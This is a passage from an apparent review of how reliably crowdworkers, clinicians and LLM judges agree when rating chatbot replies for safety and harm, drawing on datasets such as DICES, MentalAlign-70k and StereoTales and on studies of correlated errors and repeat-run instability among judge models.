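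A better solution would be to ask separately whether the chatbot said it was an AI and whether it suggested professional help. All three psychiatrists would probably have agreed on both questions. They could still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the testers would have seen that disagreement and could have decided what to do about it.

Jafari and colleagues are right that calibration has a drawback. Raters who talk long enough may learn to give the same score without having changed their minds. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), in which psychiatrists rated suicide risk in people's posts, held no training for this reason. It tested how well its written rubric worked for a psychiatrist who hadn't helped to write it, and practice with the rubric's author would have inflated agreement. Bentley's 0.77 instead measures how consistently a trained team can apply a rubric with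 regular check-ins. A company that plans to give the VERA-MH form to new raters without that training has no reason to expect the same figure.

The claim that calibration cannot work needs stronger evidence than one short session and three interviews. The researchers could revise the rubric, hold a second session and have the same psychiatrists score new replies. They could also have each psychiatrist rescore some of the old replies to check their consistency. Borgohain and Mariathas point to a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If psychiatrists are similarly inconsistent about chatbot replies, much of the disagreement that looks philosophical is noise. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that other panels need to replicate, and say that more calibration might resolve some of the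 differences.

Some disagreement would surely remain, because clinicians can agree on every fact in a transcript and still weigh competing risks differently. For example, a rule that chatbots must always say they are not professionals might prevent a lonely user from relying on one too heavily, but it might also drive away someone who has nobody else to talk to.

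## How far crowdworkers and ordinary users agree

Few testers can afford to have clinicians read thousands of chatbot replies, so many harm labels come from crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online to rate anywhere from a few items to several hundred. In one of the largest studies of such labels, two raters who read the same conversation agreed only about 57% of the time, compared with the 48% expected by chance.

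### How a crowd label is made

Researchers recruit raters through a platform such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or through a contractor. The raters read instructions and may take a short quiz on them. Researchers often include attention checks among the items, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, and drop raters who fail. Most projects collect three to five ratings per item, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The majority verdict usually becomes the label.

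Each of these steps can create or hide disagreement. Recruitment hides it when the raters have similar backgrounds. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that describe both the raters' demographics and where the raters come from. In one of them, 97% of the raters belonged to a single cultural zone.

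Agreement also depends on the instructions raters get and on whether they discuss their disagreements. In *MOMENTA* (2021), raters labeled how harmful internet memes were and whom they targeted. They had read the guidelines and discussed them, but on one set of memes their average kappas for the two tasks were only 0.241 and 0.317. After they talked through their disagreements and labeled the same memes again, the kappas rose to 0.704 and 0.815. Some raters had probably misread the guidelines at first, and others may have given in to the rest of the group. Because the raters had already discussed these memes, the higher kappas don't show how much each explanation contributed or whether the raters would agree on new memes.

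Some projects check raters' attention using harm judgments with a fixed "gold" answer, which a careful rater can fail by disagreeing. Checks that only test whether someone is reading don't have this problem. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), which collected labels for offensive tweets on Mechanical Turk, apparently ran into it. The researchers readmitted several workers after clarifying the issue with them.

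Researchers may also remove raters afterward. Aroyo's team discarded 19 of 123 raters from one set of conversations, citing suspicious speed and identical answers throughout. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes the screening of the same data and adds another warning sign, unusually frequent disagreement with other raters. Sensibly, each suspect's answers were inspected before anyone was removed. Still, a rater who marks every conversation safe may not be paying attention or may sincerely think that none of them could hurt anyone, and the answers look the same in either case. By the published counts, 14 of 61 men were removed, but only 5 of 62 women.

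### The DICES conversations

Google researchers built DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) from 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply. The table shows the two sets before the removals.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
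| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters in the pool | 173 | 123 |
| Raters per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Where raters lived | United States and India | United States |
| Traits balanced | country, gender | age, ethnicity, gender |

Aroyo and colleagues report over 2.5 million ratings, counting each answer to each question separately. Raters read and judged conversations about 115,000 times in total.

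Raters answered yes, no or unsure to questions about whether the reply could directly facilitate serious harm, showed unfair bias, contained misinformation, took a political side, or broke policies such as the one against promoting brands. A yes to any question made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

This rule can both raise and lower agreement. Two raters count as agreeing even if one objects to a reply's politics and the other to its facts. But the rule also makes small mistakes matter more. With 16 questions, a rater who wrongly answers yes 2% of the time, at random, will mark more than a quarter of safe replies unsafe. Such mistakes are likely, because the median rater in DICES-350 spent two minutes on each conversation and all its questions, or nearly twelve hours on the whole set.

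### How much the raters agreed

About 60% of the verdicts in DICES-350 were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports Krippendorff's alpha for the 104 raters who passed the screening as 0.187 among men, 0.160 among women and 0.175 between men and women, so alpha for all 104 must be about 0.17. For comparison, kappa was about 0.36 for the HealthBench physicians.

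Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha understates agreement. They suggest that it overcorrects for having twice as many safe verdicts as unsafe ones, and that a large pool contains many more pairs of people who can disagree. Neither argument is very convincing, and the low alpha reflects real disagreement among these raters. A two-to-one split is mild, and alpha averages over pairs, so adding more raters of the same kind would not lower it.

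The 104 raters' combined opinion is still very stable because there are so many of them. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single-rater reliability of 0.17 becomes roughly 0.38 for the average of three raters, 0.51 for five and 0.96 for all 104. A second pool of 104 similar people would give nearly the same share of "unsafe" votes for each conversation, but the share would often change between one panel of three and another.

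Homan and colleagues give an example in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user gets back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. If testers had drawn three raters at random, a majority would have said "unsafe" about 63% of the time. The reply was unsafe according to 70% of the Black raters but only 36% of the White raters. A majority of three Black raters would have labeled it unsafe about 78% of the time, and a majority of three White raters about 30%. A majority label does not show this disagreement, though some methods keep the minority's verdict.

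### Which raters say "unsafe"

Homan and colleagues fitted a probit model to the verdicts from both sets, given by 252 raters. They present the effects of rater traits as odds ratios, but probit coefficients don't convert directly to odds ratios, so the table turns their estimates into probabilities. For a conversation that the comparison rater has a 30% chance of marking unsafe, it shows the chance that an otherwise similar rater with the trait would do the same.

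| Rater | Compared with | Chance of "unsafe" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | White rater | 73% (60 to 83) |
| Indigenous | White rater | 62% (38 to 82) |
| Latine | White rater | 39% (26 to 54) |
| Black | White rater | 35% (22 to 50) |
| East Asian | White rater | 12% (6 to 21) |
| Woman | Man | 38% (29 to 48) |

Younger raters also marked more conversations unsafe than older raters did, and this was one of the most certain effects. The paper's estimates, plot and discussion all show this, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite.

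The apparently large ethnic differences need careful reading. The model doesn't include the rater's country. Many of the South Asian raters presumably lived in India, so their strictness may have as much to do with living there, or with how the Indian contractors explained the task, as with ethnicity. Only ten raters were Indigenous. When Homan and colleagues let the effects of ethnicity depend on gender and other traits, ethnicity alone no longer had a clear effect for most groups. Most clearly, South Asian women flagged more conversations than White raters, and East Asian women flagged fewer.

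The same estimates show that verdicts depend almost as much on the rater as on the conversation. On the model's scale, differences between conversations account for about 32% of the variation in verdicts, and differences in raters' strictness account for about 28%. Among the HealthBench physicians, differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4%, which is on a different scale but still far lower. Raters' strictness probably matters more in DICES because its questions are broad and a yes to any one of them is enough for a harmful verdict.

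### What later analyses confirmed

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether people who share a trait agree with each other more than they agree with everyone else. In DICES-350, neither age nor gender made a significant difference on its own. Ethnicity did: Latine raters agreed among themselves about 14% more than they agreed with others. The result for age here doesn't contradict the finding on age, because one group can be stricter than another without its members agreeing about which replies are bad.

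Results were more striking for groups defined by both ethnicity and gender. White men agreed with each other 26% more than with people outside their group, and they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women agreed with each other only about half as much as with people outside their group. But each group had only nine people, so two or three unusual people could have produced either result. The White men's figure was one of only two for DICES-350 that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

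In 2026, Saakyan and colleagues re-analyzed DICES-990 along with seven other datasets. They confirmed that demographic traits predict safety verdicts, but in DICES-990, accounting for raters' age, gender and ethnicity reduced the unexplained differences between them by only 7.4%. Adding cultural zone reduced the remainder by another 6.5%. Most of the differences were between individuals within the same group.

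In a newer dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people recruited on Prolific each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. The prompts were users' requests rather than chatbot replies, and most were deliberately borderline. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. The result in DICES is similar. Individual strictness accounts for 28% of the variation there, and raters' traits explain 7.4% of that, or about 2% of the total. In *PluriHarms*, people who had seen more abuse online gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues rightly call these effects a systematic signal, but a team that balanced its raters on all these traits would still see nearly all of the disagreement.

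Small average effects can still matter for particular replies, as the lynching example shows. Saakyan and colleagues tried to count such cases by looking for items that only one cultural group would call unsafe. In DICES-990, where the groups were in effect the United States and India, 130 of the 990 conversations (13%) qualified. Only Indian raters objected to 107 of these, and only American raters objected to the other 23.

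This count probably overstates cultural disagreement. If Indian raters were stricter about everything, many borderline conversations would pass the halfway mark in India but not in the United States, even if raters in both countries ranked them in the same order. The lopsided split fits that explanation. The threshold was also low, since a conversation qualified if the one-sided verdict was more likely than not. When Saakyan and colleagues required a probability of 70%, the rate across their datasets fell from roughly 10% to about 3%.

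### Lay raters and experts on the same replies

Every conversation in DICES-350 also has a label from one of Google's trust and safety experts that five others checked. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert's label in 34% of conversations. Only the expert said "unsafe" in 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. If the experts marked about half the conversations unsafe, as the sampling plan suggests, the crowd marked only about 40% of those unsafe.

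With 104 raters, random mistakes can't explain such a large gap. Part of it may arise because these experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so they know what the company prohibits better than someone new to the rules. The voting rule also contributed, because a reply that 45% of raters consider unsafe counts as safe, although a cautious company might want to know about it.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared lay and expert ratings of emotional support from an AI. They had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and either told it to act as a friend or a therapist or gave it no role. Two people from a university counseling program rated 60 of the replies. The lay raters, 94 American adults recruited through Prolific, each rated three replies from a slightly larger pool that included those 60.

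The raters looked for nine behaviors, which Chi and colleagues grouped into three categories. "Soothe" covers comfort and reassurance, "Reframe" covers offering another way of seeing the situation, and "Endorse" covers adopting the user's version of events. If someone complains that a friend canceled dinner, a reply saying the friend obviously doesn't care about them endorses a guess as if it were a fact. Endorsing can entrench a grievance while sounding kind, though it isn't always harmful.

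| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between single lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average against expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Behaviors both experts saw that the lay majority also saw | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Behaviors neither expert saw that the lay majority also didn't see | 59% | 80% | 86% |

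The expert figures are weighted kappas and the lay figures are ICCs, but the two are nearly equivalent with the squared weights used here. The experts clearly agreed with each other more than the lay raters did about soothing. The gap is less certain for endorsement, where the 95% intervals overlap (0.04 to 0.64 for the experts and −0.01 to 0.19 for the lay raters). The experts' higher agreement may reflect practice as well as clinical training, since each expert applied the nine-part rubric to 60 replies and each lay rater applied it to three.

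The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that both experts marked. Chi and colleagues conclude that ratings by ordinary users have a blind spot. The other ratings support this well. Lay raters found the friend's replies about as helpful as the therapist's (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although the friend endorsed more and reframed less. A company choosing between the two by user ratings would not notice that difference.

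But the third row of the table suggests that lay raters can spot endorsement, though unreliably. About three of them rated each reply, and their average agreed with the experts' average at 0.41, roughly as well as the experts agreed with each other. That is surprisingly good for raters with an individual reliability of 0.08. Averaging the scores of ten or twenty lay raters might recover much of what three of them miss. A majority vote might not, because if only 40% of people notice a particular endorsement, a larger panel is even more likely to miss it.

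The lay raters also had the opposite problem, often reporting soothing where neither expert saw any. They may have been responding to a reply's general warmth. In the case of the man whose heart was racing, a lay rater would probably notice that the chatbot was calm and kind, but would need some knowledge of anxiety to suspect, as the third rater did, that this kindness could keep him coming back for reassurance.

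Experts also lack some relevant knowledge. A counselor can recognize that a response endorses a user's view that a friend is selfish, but can't tell from the transcript whether the friend really is selfish, in which case agreeing may be the decent thing to do. Experts may also not know how a phrase sounds to the people it refers to. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that demographic groups varied widely in their ratings of AI-generated images even where the experts were unanimous. A unanimous expert panel is therefore weak evidence that the public would agree.

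Chi's study also had no actual users in either group. The lay raters read replies to a stranger's problem, and nobody tracked what happened to the people who wrote the posts. The study can show that lay raters overlook something experts notice, but not that the overlooked behavior harmed anyone.

### Whether raters agree with themselves

Raters may disagree because they hold different views or because they are careless or undecided. Averaging their ratings is appropriate for carelessness or indecision, but it loses information when their views differ. Testers can check directly which cause applies by showing the same people the same items again after a delay.

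Suppose a rater labels responses as harmful or not harmful, but picks the label she didn't intend a random fifth of the time. If she repeats the task with the same error rate, she will match her earlier labels 68% of the time. Two raters with identical opinions and that error rate will match each other just as often. So if raters agree with one another on 68% of responses and with themselves on 68%, there is no sign that their opinions differ. But if they agree with themselves on 95%, nearly all the disagreement comes from differences between raters.

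DICES comes close to testing whether raters give the same verdict when they judge a conversation twice. Raters judged its 990 conversations in two phases, and 13 people took part in both. Some of them may well have judged the same conversation twice, but Homan and colleagues don't report how often their verdicts matched. In the study of emotional support, each lay rater saw each reply only once.

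Without repeated items, researchers can separate only part of the disagreement from random noise. The 28% of variation in DICES that comes from individual strictness must be fairly stable, because it shows up across hundreds of conversations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise found in a case study that disagreement came largely from steady personal tendencies rather than random noise.

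The remaining 40% in DICES is harder to interpret. It includes every case where a rater was unusually strict or lenient about one particular conversation, whether from conviction or by mistake. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that label variation may be due more to individuals' reactions to certain items than to either the raters' characteristics or the items alone. That may be right, but if each rater labels an item only once, we can't distinguish an unusual view of it from a misreading.

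Rating 35 of the 350 conversations a second time would have taken each DICES rater only a little over an hour, at two minutes per conversation. The researchers would have needed to wait a week or two first, so that raters judged the conversations again instead of remembering their answers.

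## How far LLM judges agree with people, with one another and with themselves

LLM judges are much easier to retest than people, because a judge can label the same reply ten times in a minute and has no memory of its earlier answers. In recent tests, judges changed at most about 9% of their safety verdicts when they received exactly the same text again. They disagree with one another much more often. Their agreement with people ranges from very good to very poor, depending on the model, the rubric and the replies.

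### What a judge receives and returns

Many LLM judges are general-purpose models given written instructions. Testers put the rubric, the user's message and the chatbot's reply into one prompt and ask for a verdict in a fixed format. The model writes its answer as ordinary text, and software then extracts the label.

Studies differ in how many questions they put to a judge at once. Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, put one yes/no question in each prompt. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six questions about each reply in a single prompt and requested a one-line reason for each answer. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked judges for verdicts on the actions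 of AI agents and had to drop 55 of Gemini 3 Flash's 300 cases because software couldn't read its malformed output.

The other kind of judge is a trained classifier, usually a smaller language model that developers have trained further on labeled examples, so much of its definition of harm is built in. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used three of them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns "safe" or "unsafe" according to the MLCommons hazard categories. Google's ShieldGemma returns the probability that a response violates each of four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Testers choose the cut-off, and in this study they marked a response unsafe if any of the four probabilities exceeded 0.5. Allen AI's WildGuard labels separately whether the response refuses and whether it is harmful.

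None of ShieldGemma's four policies clearly covers bad medical reassurance, so it would probably rate the reply to the man with the racing heart as safe. Testers could ask a prompted judge about exactly that risk, and this flexibility is its main advantage. But a prompted judge also has its own definition of harm from training. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) describe a judge as first working out what kind of content it is reading and how severe it is, then applying the written policy. They tested 13 judges and found that most tended to keep to their own idea of safety when the policy departed from it, so a judge can understand a reply correctly and still apply the wrong rule.

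### Agreement with people

A 2026 study compared both kinds of judge on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, using human raters' majority verdicts as reference labels.

| | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 |
| Three prompted judges | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.06 to 0.65 |

The classifier flagged nearly every response that people called harmful, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. The three prompted judges' flags were mostly right, but the most sensitive judge missed about a third of the harmful responses and the least sensitive missed 94%. For every 100 responses that people called harmful, the classifier flagged about 117 responses in total, the most sensitive prompted judge flagged between 69 and 80, and the least sensitive flagged 6 or 7.

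Prompted judges can do much better than this. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator labeled the same 185 responses and reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether a response gave operationally useful harmful content. That question is fairly narrow, and the researchers deliberately included extra unsafe responses, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. The study used only one human annotator, so it doesn't show whether other people would have agreed with that annotator or with Claude.

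A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared four judges, all using the same rubric, with human labels on 200 responses. Agreement with the labels was 93% for GPT-4o-mini, 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 84.5% for Llama Guard 2 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the four. These percentages don't show whether Claude Sonnet 5 was too strict, was too lenient or used a different definition.

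The 93% is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. The published totals imply that the humans agreed with 99 of the "unsafe" labels but found 13 harmful responses among the 100 labeled safe. In a test of a fairly safe chatbot, the judge would call most responses safe. If it flagged 100 out of 1,000, and each kind of label were wrong as often as in the sample, it would catch 99 harmful responses and miss about 117, a sensitivity of only 46%. The researchers call their harmful response rates "mild under-estimates", but for such a chatbot they could be less than half the true rate.

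### Judging replies to people with psychosis

Reese and colleagues tested LLM judges on chatbot replies to simulated users with delusions or hallucinations. They had Claude rewrite published descriptions of such patients as first-person messages, then collected replies to 16 of these messages from four chatbots. Two people answered seven yes/no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their answers agreed with a kappa of 0.80, and they settled their disagreements by discussion to produce the reference labels.

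Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.75 with those labels, a Qwen model 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, about the same as Gemini alone. Whenever Qwen and Kimi made the same mistake, they outvoted Gemini.

Agreement depended heavily on the question. Gemini matched the reference labels perfectly on whether the reply had failed to suggest professional help, and the panel reached 0.97. The panel reached only 0.34 on whether the reply encouraged or embellished the delusion. Each figure is imprecise because it is based on 64 replies, but clinicians show the same pattern: they agree more about what a reply contains than about how to interpret it.

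The paper's title calls the evaluation "clinically-validated", and psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions, but the two raters had no clinical training. The 0.75 therefore shows that Gemini can apply the written questions about as consistently as a careful layperson. Clinicians might have answered some of the questions differently, and they might also dispute the questions themselves. One question counts any challenge to a delusion as a fault, yet the paper also cites treatment guidelines that recommend encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and offering other explanations.

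### Inflated scores in mental health

In MentalAlign-70k, described in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored replies to 1,000 mental health conversations. Each conversation had ten replies, nine from language models and one from a person, and each reply received seven scores from 1 to 5. The researchers left out each LLM judge's scores for models from its own family.

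| Judge | ICC with experts, safety (95% interval) | ICC with experts, guidance | Inflation, safety | Inflation, empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.69 (0.33 to 0.96) | 0.88 | +0.12 | +0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 (0.12 to 0.86) | 0.85 | +0.22 | +0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.87) | 0.86 | +0.21 | +0.70 |
| o4-mini | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.70) | 0.95 | +0.25 | +0.58 |

Inflation is the judge's average score minus the experts' average. The type of ICC used here ignores such steady differences. It also compares averages over all the conversations, so it measures whether a judge and the experts rank about nine sources of replies in the same order, not whether they agree about any single reply.

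Badawi and colleagues conclude that testers can't yet automate safety scoring reliably, and suggest that current models may lack the expertise for it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the low ICCs is that the nine language models differed little in safety, so even a good judge would have trouble ranking them. The experts' average safety scores for the models all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, whereas their guidance scores ran from 3.07 to 4.51. The judges' scores were closer to the experts' on safety than on guidance, with a typical error of about 0.7 points compared with 1.0 to 1.2. The intervals are also too wide to tell which judge was best on safety.

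The inflation is a more serious problem than it appears from the table. In the comparison with o4-mini, the experts' average for safety was about 4.72 out of 5, so inflation could add at most 0.28 points, and o4-mini's average was 0.25 higher. That average of 4.97 means that o4-mini gave less than full marks to at most about 3% of the replies, while the experts must have marked down at least 7% to average 4.72. So o4-mini gave a perfect safety score to more than half of the replies in which the experts had seen a problem. Subtracting a constant from its scores would correct the average but wouldn't identify those replies.

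The experts' scores are also open to question. Badawi and colleagues report that the experts took 5 to 10 minutes to review a conversation with its ten replies. They gave each reply seven scores, so they spent about 4 to 9 seconds per score, including reading time.

### Agreement between judges

Vishnubhotla and colleagues did their study at the National Research Council Canada for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 requests for advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance, hiring and visas, and 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. The six judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Command A and GPT-4o-mini itself. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the six judges for the English replies, with raw agreement in brackets.

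| Question about the reply | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

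The researchers also translated everything into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. For safety, alpha was just below zero on advice in every language, while on violence and crime it ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. However, the French and Farsi results for advice are identical in all twelve figures. This looks like a copying error, so the advice results for one of these languages are probably missing.

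On advice, the judges agreed about safety no better than chance, mostly because of one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the replies unsafe, on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other five judges each marked most or nearly all of them safe. If five judges mark every reply safe and a sixth marks every reply unsafe, two judges picked at random will agree two thirds of the time, but alpha will be −0.20. The actual figures are not far from these.

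The judges therefore differed mainly over whether a chatbot may give this kind of advice at all. Both answers are defensible, and without human labels the study can't show which one people would prefer. A sentence in the rubric settling this question might have removed much of the disagreement, if Haiku had followed it. The other five judges agreed almost unanimously, but this isn't strong evidence of reliability because they passed almost everything. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the replies, gave all of its own advice the same safety verdict in all six languages.

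The better agreement on violence and crime also needs careful interpretation. GPT-4o-mini had mostly refused these requests or replied with standard disclaimers, so a judge could usually reach the right safety verdict by recognizing a refusal. The judges agreed very well about refusals (0.90), but they might have agreed much less about replies that partly answered the request.

The researchers read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on advice and noticed that it often overlooked missing warnings, even though it had been asked about warnings. In one case, the reply predicted a user's credit score in a single confident sentence with no caveat. In general, the judge was better at recognizing what a reply contained than at noticing what it lacked. This would be a serious weakness in judging the reply to the man with the racing heart, which is flawed partly because the chatbot failed to ask a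 question.

Judges disagree about the behavior of AI agents too. In Weng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 88% of cases but with Gemini 3 Flash on only 63%. The researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous cases, which will have lowered both figures.

### When models agree more than people do

On some questions, language models agree with one another more than people do. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) studied associations that appear unusually often in AI-written stories, such as casting women as administrative assistants. They asked 247 adults in the UK and 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate from 1 to 5 how far each of 1,580 associations reinforces a harmful stereotype.

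For a typical association, the standard deviation of the ratings was 0.61 among the models and 1.00 among the people. The models gave the top score only a third as often as people did, but their average ratings differed more from one association to the next, so their closer agreement didn't come just from staying near the middle of the scale. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, the reliability of a single rater is about 0.6 for the models and 0.2 for the people. The figure for people is close to the 0.17 among the DICES crowdworkers.

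Although the models agreed more with one another, their ratings didn't match people's especially closely. Individual models' ratings correlated with the average human ratings at between 0.46 (Grok 4) and 0.59. Newer models did no better than older ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both reached 0.58, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.55.

The models also tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. They underestimated the harm of stereotypes about religion, immigration status, income, education and age, and slightly overestimated it for gender. Some companies' models were harsher overall than others, but after Le Jeune and colleagues removed those differences, American, European and Chinese models showed much the same pattern.

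Averaging the ratings of all 23 models raised the correlation with people from about 0.55 to 0.64. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging should have canceled most of them and raised the correlation to nearly 0.8, roughly the highest that the noise in the human ratings allows. This estimate is approximate, but the shortfall is large, and the most likely explanation is that the models share errors. "Error" here only means a departure from the views of one British panel, about 90% of whom were White. A panel from another country might have agreed with the models on some of these stereotypes.

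### Why shared training makes agreement weaker evidence

Suppose three judges each give the right yes/no verdict 80% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, they will be unanimous on 52% of replies, and only 1.5% of those unanimous verdicts will be wrong. If they all make the same mistakes, they will be unanimous every time and wrong 20% of the time. Agreement is higher in the second case, even though the second and third judges add no information.

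Language models can make the same mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same internet text, use similar methods to make them safe, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. If five models have all learned to treat a disclaimer as a sign of a responsible reply, they will all pass the reply about the racing heart, and a tester who consults all five will learn little more than by consulting one.

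Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. The effective number of votes is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with uncorrelated errors count as nine votes, and nine with identical errors count as one. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no panel could be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes, however many models the testers added.

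The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of these unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member (71.8%). Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

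By the same measure, Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The comparison favors people because the right answer was defined as the majority human view, so a model that avoided a mistake most people made would be marked wrong. Judging sentences is also a different task from judging harm, although Kohli again found about two effective votes when the panel had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The results from *StereoTales* and Reese's panel suggest that harm judgments have a similar problem.

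People share errors too. Many of the doctors who read Boberg's schizophrenia cases made the same wrong diagnosis, and psychiatrists in New York shared habits that their colleagues in London did not. But testers have some hope of finding people whose errors differ, because they can recruit raters from different countries, professions and age groups. Choosing models from different brands gives much less assurance that their errors will differ. A panel of LLM judges can still expose disagreement, as Haiku's verdicts on advice did. Its unanimous verdicts are much less informative, so testers should check a sample of them against human labels, along with the disputed ones.

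### The same judge, asked again

A language model chooses each word by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely word, and so give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. In practice the answers sometimes differ, probably because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which word ranks first when two are almost equally likely.

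Weng and colleagues ran every case through each judge three times at temperature 0, with identical prompts, and counted how often two runs gave different verdicts. The rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest rate even though it was by far the most powerful of the five. Gemini's rate is slightly too low because it excludes cases with malformed output. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), prompted judges including GPT-6 Astra changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts on unchanged cases, while the classifier Llama Guard 3 changed none on the task where the researchers tested it.

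The changes are concentrated in a minority of prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick the better of two models' answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times per prompt at temperature 0. It did not test judgments of harm. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, two runs disagreed 32% of the time on average, about as often as if the verdicts had split eight to two. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same pattern at temperature 1, also on a preference task. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changed about 14% of their verdicts overall, but their verdicts stayed the same on many questions and split almost evenly on a few.

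These random changes largely cancel out in a benchmark average. In the test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model won overall in all ten runs. The changes matter more when a single verdict has consequences, such as whether a company reviews a particular conversation. Testers can also run the judge several times and send any reply with a split verdict to a person, because a split is a sign that the case is close. In Beck's study, psychiatrists' own doubts were similarly a sign that a colleague might disagree.

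Consistency is only weak evidence that a judge is right. One of Norman and colleagues' judges repeated its verdicts almost perfectly but favored whichever answer appeared in a certain position. In Weng and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash gave opposite yes/no verdicts on 37% of cases, far more than random changes between runs can explain. If those cases have right answers, one of the two judges was wrong each time they disagreed. At least one judge must therefore have been wrong in half or more of the disagreements, or at least 18% of all cases, and it would make most of the same mistakes if the testers ran it again.

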